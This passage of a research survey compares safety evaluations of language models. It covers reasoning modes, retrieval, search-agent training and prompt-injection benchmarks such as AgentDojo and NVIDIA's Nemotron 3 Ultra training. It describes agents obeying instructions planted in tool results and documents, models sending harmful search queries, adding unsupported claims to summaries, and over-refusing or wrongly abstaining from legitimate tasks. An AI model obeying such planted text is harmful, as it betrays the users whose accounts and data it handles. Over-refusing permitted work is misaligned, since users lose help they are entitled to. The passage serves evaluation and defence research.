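| Qwen3-14B | *When Models Outthink Their Safety* | 32.3% | 35.6% |
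| Qwen3-32B | *When Models Outthink Their Safety* | 30.9% | 41.5% |

The rate rose by between 2 and 11 points in all seven comparisons, though Latif and colleagues found that chance could explain the small rise for their 8B model (p = 0.0535). The increases are small compared with the gap that Yong and Bach found between reasoning models and their parent models, which is consistent with training accounting for more of that gap than the reasoning trace does. The comparison is rough because the models differ.

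Latif and colleagues found larger increases, of 5 to 13 points, when they also counted harmful material in the reasoning trace. When they reworded the requests in 20 styles, the models complied with 98% to 99% of requests in the most effective style with reasoning on, and 93% to 95% with it off.

*SafeRBench* (2025) reports that reasoning made the smallest Qwen3 model and the 235-billion-parameter one riskier, but made the mid-sized models safer. The mid-sized models refused more often and gave less detail that could be used for harm. This conflicts with the rises at 8B, 14B and 32B in the table. The tests used different prompts and scoring, so whether reasoning makes mid-sized models safer or riskier may depend on the kind of request.

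Latif and colleagues tested only harmful requests, so their results do not show whether reasoning also reduces over-refusal. In an example from *When Thinking Backfires* (2025), a user asked Qwen3-4B for a strategy to multiply the profit on GameStop shares tenfold with borrowed money, ignoring the risks. The model refused with reasoning off and started to work out a strategy with it on. The paper treats the request as malicious, but another tester might consider the refusal excessive and prefer an answer that explains the risks. If many of the requests that the model answers only with reasoning on are like this one, the harmful compliance rate overstates how much reasoning reduces safety.

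### Graded effort when the harm is not obvious

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss models at three levels of reasoning effort, using requests whose harmful aim becomes clear only when the model combines separate pieces of information in the prompt. A response counted as unsafe only if a judge gave it the highest score for fulfilling that aim. The table shows the share of safe responses.

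| Model and prompt length | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, no added text | 72% | 91% | 92% |
| gpt-oss-120b, 64,000 tokens | 12% | 40% | 63% |
| gpt-oss-20b, 16,000 tokens | 7% | 60% | 76% |

Here more reasoning made the models much safer. Fu and colleagues found that at low effort, gpt-oss-20b combined the information but failed to recognise the result as harmful in 73% of its responses, compared with 13% at high effort. Reasoning very little could have made a model safer by leaving it unable to work out the harmful aim and help with it, but gpt-oss-20b could nearly always piece together harmless requests of the same form.

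The contrast with Qwen3 has at least two plausible explanations. One is that OpenAI trained gpt-oss to reason about safety rules, so a longer trace gives it more chance to apply them. Another is that the requests differ, since a model can recognise an openly harmful request with little reasoning but may need more to notice a concealed aim. Running Qwen3 on the concealed requests in both modes would help separate them.

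*Strong but Brittle* (2025) found, however, that raising gpt-oss's reasoning effort gave no extra protection against attacks aimed at the reasoning itself.

### Resuming an agent just after it reads an injection

*The Window Is in the Reasoning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the most careful comparison for prompt injection. It uses AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and workplace-chat tasks in which some tool results contain planted instructions. Jia and colleagues recorded Qwen3-8B's sessions with reasoning off and replayed each one up to the point where the model had just read the planted instructions. From there, they let the model continue in each mode, usually eight times with reasoning off and four with it on. They replayed the sessions so that both modes would face the same injection. If they had run each task from the start in both modes, the agent might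 have taken different steps and never read the same injection.

The model counted as following the injection if it made a tool call that changed something and included one of the attacker's details, such as an account number. Partial successes also counted, such as a payment to the attacker's account with the wrong subject line.

| Model | Tasks | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Banking | 60% | 38% |
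| Qwen3-8B | Slack (workplace chat) | 78% | 67% |
| Qwen3-8B | Workspace (office) | 8% | 6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Travel | 49% | 44% |
| Qwen3-8B | All four | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-14B | Banking | 94% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | Banking | 6% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Banking | 44% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Slack | 83% | 98% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Banking and Slack | 13% | 12% |

Reasoning reduced how often both Qwen3 models followed the injection, but increased it for NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a closed Google model. It made almost no difference to SmolLM3, a small open model from Hugging Face. DeepSeek-v4-flash followed the injection in none of 60 continuations with reasoning off and one of 60 with it on.

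Switching Qwen3's reasoning on or off normally also changes the sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks each token. To check whether this mattered, Jia and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on the banking tasks with reasoning off but with the settings meant for reasoning mode. The rate fell only from 60% to 59%. Turning reasoning on with the same settings lowered it to 38%, so the settings cannot explain the difference.

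Nemotron Nano used the same sampling settings in both modes and scored nearly the same on tool calling, so neither sampling nor tool-calling ability seems likely to explain why its rate of following the injection rose from 6% to 51%. The true rate with reasoning on may be higher, because the model often ran out of space while reasoning, and Jia and colleagues counted those runs as not following the injection.

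One possible explanation is that a model trained mostly on solving problems treats a planted instruction as part of the problem, but Jia and colleagues did not test what causes the difference between models. All the models in the table also continued sessions that Qwen3-8B had begun, which may have affected some of them more than others.

The benefit of reasoning also depended on the wording of the attack. The 22-point drop on the banking tasks came with AgentDojo's standard injection, which is written to look like a message from the user. With two other attacks, reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's rate by only 7 points each, from 36% to 29% and from 45% to 38%. The traces were about as long, so the benefit does not depend on trace length alone.

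Jia and colleagues also measured how far the outcome was already fixed when the model read the injection. Let $p(s)$ be the probability that the model follows the injection from starting point $s$, and $\bar{y}$ the average rate over all starting points. The share of the variation that was already fixed is

$$V = \frac{\text{Var}_s[p(s)]}{\bar{y}(1 - \bar{y})}$$

$V$ is 1 if the model always follows the injection from half of the starting points and never from the rest, and 0 if it follows the injection half the time from every starting point. For Qwen3-8B, $V$ fell from 0.91 with reasoning off to 0.62 with it on, so what the model happened to write in its trace affected whether it followed the injection. Yamaguchi and colleagues found the same for refusal.

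This makes single runs less reliable. On the travel tasks, two runs of Qwen3-8B from the same point agreed 95% of the time with reasoning off but only 68% with it on. Jia and colleagues estimate that a tester who ran each travel task once per mode would have a 14% chance of finding that reasoning made the model more vulnerable, when reasoning made it slightly less vulnerable.

### Whether more reasoning makes models more robust

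Research from OpenAI supported the idea that reasoning protects against attacks. *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) varied how much OpenAI's closed models o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned before answering. In one test, the model had to answer a question from a web page that contained both the answer and planted instructions to output a particular word. As the model reasoned more, the attack success rate fell to zero in most settings. Results were similar for attacks on arithmetic problems. The researchers did not train the models against any of these attacks.

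More reasoning did not help when an automated attacker kept rephrasing requests for harmful information. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity about what counted as a successful attack. The attacker could remove the harmful purpose from a request, and the grader still counted an answer as a success even though it might not break OpenAI's rules. Success was unambiguous in the web page and arithmetic tests.

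Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules at five levels of reasoning, without being told the level. They needed an average of 11 attempts per success at the lowest level and about 23 at the highest. The average was close to 16 at all three levels in between, so the improvement was not steady.

Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions for a safe response. The model must be able to separate instructions from data, suitable rules must exist, the model must know them, and it must be able to apply them to unfamiliar cases. They claim that more reasoning helps only with applying the rules.

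In reply, Wu, Xiang and colleagues tested 12 open reasoning models in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025). They set a reasoning budget between 100 and 16,000 tokens. They made a model answer when it reached the limit, and added the word "Wait" to keep it reasoning if it was about to stop early.

Their prompt injection results initially agreed with OpenAI's. Alibaba's QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of the planted instructions with the smallest reasoning budget and about 75% with the largest. But the prompt warned the models not to follow other instructions in the data, and Wu and colleagues credit the improvement mainly to this warning, which longer reasoning helped the models apply. More reasoning made little difference on openly harmful requests, of which Qwen3-8B refused about 70% at every budget.

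The results reversed when Wu and colleagues graded the trace instead of the final answer. With DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 14B, the share of traces that showed no sign of following the injection fell from about 90% to below 20% as the budget grew. They offer a simple argument for why this should happen. If every token has at least a probability $p$ of being unsafe, then the chance of at least one unsafe token in a trace of $L$ tokens is

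$$\Pr(\text{unsafe}) \geq 1 - (1 - p)^L$$

With $p = 0.0001$, that chance is at least 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. This assumes the risk never disappears, which may be false once a model has decided to refuse. Wu and colleagues concede that an unsafe trace matters little in prompt injection, where the attacker wants to change the final output. It matters more for harmful requests, because a user can read dangerous details in the trace.

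An agent that calls tools while it reasons can cause harm before it reaches a final answer. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling models that they could call outside software from within their reasoning traces. As the reasoning budget grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens, the share of cases in which Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe calls fell from 100% to about 87%. Part of the fall may be because a model limited to 100 tokens has little room to make any call.

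The more recent *Climbing the Hill* (2026) found a small benefit from higher reasoning effort in GPT-5.6-Terra, a closed OpenAI model. On one set of agent tasks, the success rate of a single injection attempt fell from 19.4% at low effort to 17.6% at high effort.

Differences in conditions explain much of the disagreement. More reasoning helped when the model had an unambiguous rule to apply and only its final answer counted. It helped little with openly harmful or ambiguous requests, and it increased the risk when the reasoning trace itself could cause harm. Nemotron Nano and Gemini fit this account less well. An injection disguised as a user's request may prevent a model from separating instructions from data, and more reasoning could then help it carry out the wrong request. But Qwen3-8B benefited most from reasoning against that same attack, so developers need to test each model.

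### Effort and abstention in coding agents

An agent sometimes needs to recognise that it should do nothing. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 reports of software bugs that someone had already fixed. The right response was to leave the program unchanged, though agents could still edit its tests and documentation.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at low reasoning effort, 63.3% at medium, 64.3% at high and 65.8% at extra high. The margin of error on each figure is about 7 points, so the rise could easily be chance. In the main experiment, the same model scored 60.5% at extra-high effort, lower than the low-effort result here. GPT-5.4 mini is a closed model, so this is only indirect evidence about open ones. In AbstentionBench, a longer reasoning limit likewise did not improve abstention in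 the open model s1.1.

Changing the instructions had a much larger effect. When Gloaguen and colleagues told GPT-5.4 mini to edit the code to resolve the issue, it correctly abstained in 36.5% of cases. When they told it to reproduce the bug first and to make no change if the bug was already fixed, the figure rose to 88.5%. When they told it to reproduce the bug but didn't mention that it could abstain, the figure was 47.5%. They conclude that the model needs to be told that doing nothing can be a success, and suspect that its training consisted mostly of tasks that required a change.

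The prompt that worked best also made the agent too passive. On 150 bugs that an earlier attempt had failed to fix properly, GPT-5.4 mini wrongly left the code unchanged 77.3% of the time when given the plain bug report and 93.6% when told to abstain if nothing needed fixing.

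## Tests with retrieved documents

A model that often invents facts when answering from memory may do better if a search step gives it the right document, which is one of the main reasons companies use retrieval. This works only if the model keeps to the document. The added text can also change which requests the model refuses.

### DeepSeek-R1's summaries

In early 2025, Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, had DeepSeek-R1 and the ordinary assistant DeepSeek-V3 summarise the same 1,000 or so articles. It checked the summaries with HHEM, a model it built to detect unsupported claims. HHEM scores each summary against its article from 0 (unfaithful) to 1 (fully consistent), and Vectara counts scores below 0.5 as hallucinations. Vectara also used pairs of general-purpose language models as judges, following a method from Google. The table, from Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates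 more than DeepSeek-V3*, shows the share of summaries that each judge counted as hallucinations. It also includes two closed OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1.

| Judge | V3 | R1 | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 3.9% | 14.3% | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 4.4% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.0% | 3.1% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.7% | 3.9% | 1.9% | 1.4% |

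R1 had a higher hallucination rate than V3 with every judge, but the gap is 10 points with HHEM and little more than 1 point with the others. On 1,000 articles, 1 point is 10 summaries, which could be chance. R1's median HHEM score (0.91) was also close to V3's (0.93), so its typical summary was about as faithful, and the difference came from a larger minority of low scores. For the OpenAI models, even which one hallucinates more depends on the judge.

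HHEM found a still larger gap between two open models from Alibaba, 3.0% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and 16.1% for the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview.

### True statements that the source does not contain

HHEM checks only whether the article supports a statement, so it may count a true statement as a hallucination. To see how much this mattered, Vectara took 50 articles for which HHEM had flagged one DeepSeek model's summary but not the other's, and had five people check both summaries. They found hallucinations in 46 of R1's summaries and 19 of V3's (Vectara, *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*).

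The annotators classed 33 of R1's 46 hallucinations as benign, meaning the article did not contain the claim but general knowledge supported it. For example, an article described police finding "plants" in a "grow house", and R1 wrote that they had found cannabis. Without the benign cases, R1 had 13 hallucinations and V3 had 12. In this sample, almost all the difference between the models came from additions that a reader would probably accept. The sample cannot show how common such additions are overall, because Vectara chose only cases where HHEM had rated the two models differently.

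Benign additions also help explain why the judges disagreed. When Vectara simply asked a language model whether R1's summaries contained hallucinations, its answers matched the annotators' 14% of the time, compared with 88% for HHEM. The model seems not to have flagged most of the benign additions. Vectara sells HHEM and presents this result as an advantage of it. However, in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, a paper on Vectara's own work, Tamber, Bao and colleagues also acknowledge limitations in current hallucination detectors.

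Whether a benign addition is an error depends on what the summary is for. Changing "plants" to "cannabis" does no harm to someone reading the news. But a lawyer summarising a contract needs to know what the contract states, and can't tell an addition from the model's memory apart from a sourced statement by how it looks. Adding details from memory also produces false statements whenever the model's memory is wrong.

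Vectara also tested whether R1's reasoning traces caused its hallucinations. V3 hallucinated at a rate of 3.3% when given R1's trace for each article, down from its usual 3.9%, and at 1.5% when told to think step by step. Reasoning before summarising seems to have made V3 more faithful, which suggests that R1's additions come from its training rather than from the trace itself. The test with R1's traces is weaker evidence, because V3 may have ignored much of their content.

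Vectara has since replaced its test with a harder one, with more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens in fields such as law and medicine. The new prompt includes an instruction to use only the passage and not outside knowledge, so a benign addition now clearly breaks an instruction. In the results Vectara published just after Google released Gemini 3 Pro, open models had both high and low hallucination rates. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1 had rates above 10%, as did several closed reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Pro at 13.6%. Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%, and the rates for the open models DeepSeek-V3.2 and IBM's Granite 4 were not much higher.

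Li and colleagues ranked gpt-oss-120b among the safest open models, yet it often adds unsupported claims to summaries, so a model can do well on one kind of safety and still do poorly on another. A ranking of finished models cannot isolate the effect of reasoning training.

### When the document lacks the answer

Suppose a user asks what time a museum closes on Sundays, and the search step returns a page that gives only the weekday closing time, 6 p.m. The model could respond in three ways:

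1. It says that the page does not give Sunday hours.
2. It remembers from pre-training that the museum closes at 5 p.m. on Sundays, and gives this as the answer. The time is correct, but the page does not support it.
3. It answers 6 p.m., as if the weekday hours applied, and is wrong.

Only the first response passes a test of faithfulness. If the test scores correct answers instead, the second is the only one that passes, and admitting the gap earns no more credit than giving the wrong time. Using that score as a training reward would encourage the model to guess, as it does for questions without documents.

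An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, tested how often models answer from memory when told not to. They took 445 harmless questions, gave each model five randomly chosen Wikipedia paragraphs, and told it to answer only from those. Because the paragraphs were random, a model that obeyed would get nothing right. Phi-3 Medium still answered 28.8% correctly and Llama 2 70B answered 21.1%, compared with 0.3% for Llama 3 8B. These figures understate how often the models answered from memory because they leave out wrong answers.

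Models also answer less accurately when useful documents are mixed with distracting ones. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five open models on 1,000 harmless questions from an existing benchmark. Accuracy was 82–92% when the documents supplied the answer, but 20–33% when most of the text was irrelevant and the benchmark limited how much of it supported the answer.

None of the models in these two tests is a reasoning model, so the results do not show whether reasoning helps a model detect that a document lacks the answer. The closest evidence, from AbstentionBench, suggests that reasoning training can make models worse at this. The reasoning models tested there abstained less often than the models they were trained from, and often made up missing numbers. But those questions did not include an instruction to keep to a source. Vectara's step-by-step prompt also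 made V3 more faithful, so reasoning training may have the opposite effect from writing out the reasoning.

Documents can also contradict each other. If a second page listed the museum's Sunday closing time as 4 p.m. and a third listed it as 5 p.m., a good answer would report the disagreement. A judge that checks only for support might accept either time, because each appears in a document. Neither An and colleagues nor Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested this case, which would require a separate check that the model mentions the conflict.

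### Harmful requests with harmless documents

An and colleagues also asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without the five Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program ranked most relevant to each. Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, judged the responses. Llama 3 8B gave unsafe responses to 0.3% of the questions without documents and 9.2% with them. Eight of the eleven models behaved very differently with documents, and most of those eight became less safe.

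The paragraphs themselves were rarely dangerous. Two judge models found harmful answers in 5.3% of the sets of five. The table shows the share of unsafe responses for some of the tested models, separately for harmless and harmful sets.

| Model | No documents | Harmless documents | Harmful documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
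| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

About 82% of Llama 3 8B's unsafe responses came when the retrieved documents were harmless. The last column probably overstates the effect of harmful documents, because the search program found them mostly for questions about malware, which models may answer more readily even without such documents.

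In a sample of unsafe responses to harmless documents, An and colleagues found that the model sometimes put the information to a harmful use, such as turning an article on how to counter climate change denial into a speech promoting that denial. In other cases the model added dangerous details from memory, although the prompt told it to use only the documents. They suspect that safety training rarely includes requests to summarise sources, so a model treats such a request as an ordinary reading task.

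Gemma 7B seems to have avoided the problem, but it also refused 22.2% of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents, usually on the grounds that the answers were missing. Its low rate of unsafe responses may therefore be due more to poor reading of the documents than to caution.

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found a similar drop in refusal when models could choose to search. The study tested GPT-4o mini and four small open models on two sets of harmful requests. The table shows the refusal rates averaged over the five models. The safety prompt told the agent to consider ethical and legal concerns before searching and to check its answer afterwards.

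| Setting | First set | With safety prompt | Second set | With safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 97% | – | 84% | – |
| Wikipedia (Agno) | 80% | 85% | 63% | 72% |
| Web (Agno) | 78% | 86% | 61% | 70% |
| Web (AutoGen) | 83% | 87% | 60% | 75% |

On these averages, the safety prompt recovered between about a third and two thirds of the loss, although Yu and colleagues conclude that prompts fail to prevent it. The web agents refused about as often as the Wikipedia agents, though Yu and colleagues also argue that wider access to sources makes agents less safe. Nearly all of the drop in refusals came with the move from a plain model to an agent.

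That move changes the model's instructions as well as the documents, because Agno and AutoGen, two software frameworks for building agents, each add their own. On the first set of requests, Qwen2.5-3B refused 55% of the time when it searched the web through Agno and 82% of the time when it used AutoGen. Some of the loss of refusal may therefore come from the framework.

### Separating the documents from the length of the prompt

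Retrieval might weaken refusal because of what the documents contain or because they make the prompt longer. To distinguish these explanations, Indira Saravanan and Fraser chose the documents instead of leaving the choice to a search program. They gave five open models 346 harmful questions in four conditions: without documents, with a Wikipedia article that contained the harmful answer, with articles on the same topic that lacked it, and with random harmless articles.

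The table shows how often each model gave the specific information requested. This differs slightly from the harmful compliance rate because the models that judged safety did not flag some accurate answers, such as descriptions of historical events.

| Model | No documents | Contains the answer | Same topic | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
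| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

The safety judges also found the most harmful responses when the article contained the answer, and the fewest with random articles. Compared with having no documents, articles on the same topic made Qwen2.5 7B considerably more harmful and Phi-4 slightly more harmful, but not the other three models. In one case, Qwen refused a question when it had no documents, but when given articles on the topic, it noted that they lacked the answer and then supplied one from memory.

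So harmless documents can weaken refusal, but the effect depends on the model. This finding is narrower than An and colleagues', perhaps partly because the models, questions and documents differed.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser conclude that a long prompt does not by itself make models unsafe. The test with random articles is weak evidence for this because the prompt told models to use only the documents supplied. In many refusals, the model said that the articles did not answer the question. That response follows the instruction, so it does not show that the model was unwilling to help. The lengths were not closely matched either. In their published example, the random articles total about 8,000 characters and the articles on the topic about 34,000. A stronger test would add irrelevant text as long as the articles on the topic and let the model answer from memory.

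The single article containing the answer did the most damage, even though the models usually received three articles in the other conditions. This is better evidence that the content of the articles matters.

### Refusal after search training

All of these tests used models as their developers released them, so they measure the effect of retrieval, not of training a model to search. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of search training by giving models the same search tool before and after that training. They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama and three sizes of Qwen2.5, all already trained as assistants, to answer harmless factual questions by searching. The reward depended on the final answer and the format.

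A judge model scored how strongly each model refused harmful requests, with scores rescaled to 0–100. On plain requests, the scores before and after training were within a point, at about 92 for Qwen and 97 for Llama. A developer who tested only plain requests would conclude that training had not weakened refusal.

The trained Qwen usually turned a harmful request into a harmless search engine query, such as one about the legal consequences of a crime. The trained Llama had a high refusal score, but it sent harmful queries in 57.1% of cases when it searched the web.

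Yang and colleagues then tested the models while requiring them to search before they could refuse. The trained models did much worse than their parent models, often sending a series of harmful queries about different parts of the request. The safety score for queries fell by up to 69.6%, compared with at most 23.8% for refusal. The parent models also did poorly. In a related experiment, apparently under the same condition, their queries scored only 36.1 for Qwen and 27.6 for Llama.

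Both models in each pair had the same tool, so the documents alone cannot explain the difference. The pattern also held for two reinforcement learning methods, though GRPO did more damage than the other. Yang and colleagues suggest that rewarding correct answers favours queries that closely match the question, which helps with factual questions but is dangerous when the question is harmful. During 200 training steps, the models became more accurate while their queries became less safe. However, Yang and colleagues did not train a copy on the same questions without search, so further training of any kind could have caused some of the damage.

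To reduce the damage, they changed the reward to

$$r = r_{\text{task}} - \lambda \max(0,\ \hat{h} \cdot \hat{d})$$

Here $r_{\text{task}}$ is the original reward, and $\hat{h}$ is the parent model's activation at the point where the search query begins, scaled to length 1. The direction $\hat{d}$ is the difference between the parent's average activations for harmful and harmless queries, also scaled to length 1. With $\lambda = 16$, a dot product of 0.04 between the two lowers the reward by 0.64. Training with the penalty on only harmless questions restored the safety of queries to the parents' level with little loss of accuracy. A penalty based on a random direction had no effect. Yang and colleagues tested the penalty only against the condition they had used to find the problem.

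*SafeSearch* (2025) instead rewards search agents for both safety and usefulness. *COMPASS* (2026) criticizes this method for focusing on queries and final answers, and proposes also training on the risky steps in between. NVIDIA included both web search and safety tasks in Nemotron 3 Ultra's reinforcement learning, so Ultra may not show the damage that Yang and colleagues found. Testing this would require scoring both Ultra's queries and its answers.

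## Prompt-injection tests on tool-using agents

In some of the retrieval tests, ordinary Wikipedia articles weakened a model's refusals. An attacker who chooses the text has a better chance of diverting the model. If the model can send email or move money, it may carry out the attacker's instructions before the user notices.

### One attack, step by step

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the simulated tasks on which Jia and colleagues later compared reasoning modes. Each test pairs a user's harmless request with an attacker's possible goal. For example, the user might ask how many appointments they have on 15 May and request a summary, while the attacker wants a security code from the user's inbox.

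1. The test software fills a simulated calendar and inbox with invented data. It puts the attacker's text somewhere an outsider could realistically write, such as the description of a meeting.
2. The agent receives the user's request and a list of tools, and calls the calendar tool.
3. The tool returns the day's appointments, including the one with the planted instruction.
4. The agent carries on until it gives a final answer. It may only summarise the appointments, or it may also look for the code and send it to the attacker.
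5. One program checks whether the agent did what the user asked, and another checks whether the attacker got the code.

Both programs inspect the state of the simulated accounts after the session, and the first can also read the agent's answer. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because planted text that diverts the agent might divert the judge too. Each user task comes with a list of the tool calls that solve it, which helps testers put the planted text where the agent will read it.

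The first version combined every user task with every attacker's goal in the same setting, which gives 629 pairs.

| Setting | Tools | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (office) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |

Testers report the attack success rate alongside two measures of usefulness. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which it completes the user's task without any harmful side effects. In the calendar example, the agent's behaviour would count as follows:

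| What the agent does | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises the appointments | yes | no |
| Summarises them and sends the code | no | yes |
| Sends the code and never answers the user | no | yes |
| Gives up after reading the planted text | no | no |

The outcome in the last row matters to an attacker who only wants to disrupt the user's work, and utility under attack is the only metric that measures it. For most of the models Debenedetti and colleagues tested, the share of tasks completed fell by 10 to 25 percentage points under attack.

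### Inability can look like resistance

An attack can fail because the agent ignores the planted instruction or because the agent tries to follow it and can't. The attack success rate combines the two:

$$\text{attack success rate} = f \times c$$

Here $f$ is the share of planted instructions that the agent tries to follow, and $c$ is the share of those attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Suppose one model tries to follow 80% of planted instructions but succeeds in only 25% of its attempts, and another tries to follow 30% and succeeds in 90%. Their attack success rates are 20% and 27%. The first model looks safer even though it is far easier to divert, and its attack success rate may rise when its developer improves its tool calling.

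Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. They suggest that weaker models often failed to complete the attacker's task even when the injection had worked. Such failures are plausible, since even the best models of that time solved fewer than 66% of the user tasks without any attack.

One way to estimate $c$ is to give the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that AgentDojo includes this test. If an agent achieves 50% of the goals when a user asks for them and 20% when they are injected, it probably tries to follow about 40% of the injections. The estimate is rough because a model may refuse some goals when a user states them openly, which makes it look less capable than it is. Another way is to count partial successes as well as completed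 attacks, as Jia and colleagues did.

Inability explains much less about recent models. *EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on AgentDojo without any added defence. The table shows how often each model completed the user's task during an attack and how often the attack succeeded.

| Model | User's task completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 79.3% | 0.0% |
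| MiMo V2.5-Pro | 76.7% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 58.6% | 62.1% |

GLM-5.2 never carried out the attack, and a lack of ability cannot explain this, because it also completed the most user tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro's low score on user tasks is probably due in part to the attacks. When Li, Ma and colleagues added software that stopped every attack, it completed 89.7% of the same kind of task.

GLM-5.2 scored zero on this test but is not immune to prompt injection. The test uses a standard attack that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, and developers may since have trained their models on similar text. On AgentDyn, a newer test with more open-ended tasks, attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded 1.7% of the time. On Agent-SafetyBench, which covers more kinds of attack, a judge model rated it fully unsafe in 14.3% of attacked sessions, although some tasks in that test are risky even without an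 attacker.

### Nemotron 3 Ultra's training against planted instructions

In *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA used simulated office tasks to train the agentic safety teacher, a specialist in resisting planted instructions. For example, the user might ask for a summary of a support ticket that contains an instruction to close the customer's account, an action that requires a separate, more sensitive tool.

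The planted instructions ask for unauthorised actions, changes to data, disruption of a service or the release of private information. NVIDIA generated them automatically:

1. Nemotron 3 Super, the attacker, writes a planted instruction.
2. Nemotron 3 Nano, the defender, attempts the user's task and reads the planted text.
3. If Nano ignores the instruction, Super rewrites it and tries again.
4. NVIDIA keeps the instruction only if Nano eventually follows it.

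This filter removes weak attacks. It also partly addresses the capability problem, because a much smaller model carried out every remaining attack. If Ultra does not carry one out, it is unlikely to be because it lacks the ability.

The filter also has a weakness, because it adapts the attacks to Nano. Ultra has about 18 times as many parameters and may already ignore many of the injected instructions that Nano follows, so training on them may improve it little. Ultra may also have weaknesses that Nano lacks, which a search against Nano would not target. NVIDIA doesn't describe repeating the search against Ultra or its teacher.

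NVIDIA then distilled the teacher's behaviour into Ultra, but had Ultra write only one turn in most of the agentic tasks. If the safety tasks were also mostly single-turn, the training would rarely have covered an agent that reads a planted instruction early in a long session and acts on it several steps later.

The attack success rates missing from the Nemotron 3 Ultra technical report are also missing from the model card (NVIDIA, 2026). The card lists synthetic prompt-injection data among the training material, without giving its size, but none of the benchmark results measures prompt injection. Readers therefore can't tell from the card whether NVIDIA succeeded in making the model more resistant.

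### What a check on tool calls misses

NVIDIA's fixed rule looks only for the attacker's chosen tool call, and some attacks never involve a forbidden call.

Suppose a recruiter asks an agent to assess a candidate from a résumé that contains hidden instructions to give a favourable assessment. The agent needs only the reading tool, so if it obeys those instructions, it distorts the assessment without calling a sensitive tool. Training that checks only for sensitive tool calls would reward this answer as much as an honest one. NVIDIA says the teacher also learns to complete the user's intended task, but the only check it describes is the one on the attacker's tool call.

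An attacker can also misuse a tool that the task requires. Li, Ma and colleagues describe a case in which the user asked an agent to buy 45 shares and a planted instruction in a tool's description turned the order into a sale. Buying and selling use the same trading tool, so the agent's choice of tool would look normal. NVIDIA designed its tasks so that the attacker's tool is never the one the user's task needs, which excludes such cases.

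Li, Ma and colleagues also tested attacks that turn an email to a client into a scam. The agent writes to the person the user named, so only the message's content reveals the attack. Across five models without added defences, 9 of 15 such attacks succeeded. Protective software found by an automatic search, run separately for each model, greatly reduced the success of most other kinds of attack but left this one at 9 of 15. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that these attacks are hard to stop as well as to score.

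AgentDojo separately checks whether the agent completed the user's task, which could catch some distorted answers. For example, the agent would fail this check if planted text made it report three appointments when there were four. But the check covers only what its designers thought to test, and an open-ended request, such as assessing a candidate, has no single correct answer to compare against.

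### Nemotron 3 Ultra on another group's test

In an appendix, Li, Ma and colleagues provide the closest thing to an independent measurement of Ultra. They used DecodingTrust-Agent, a set of simulated tasks in which agents manage files, handle finances or work for a telephone company. In each area, they gave the agent 35 tasks with an indirect attack, which hides the harmful goal in a file, a record or a tool's description. They also gave it 35 with a direct attack, which tests refusal because the user asks for something harmful.

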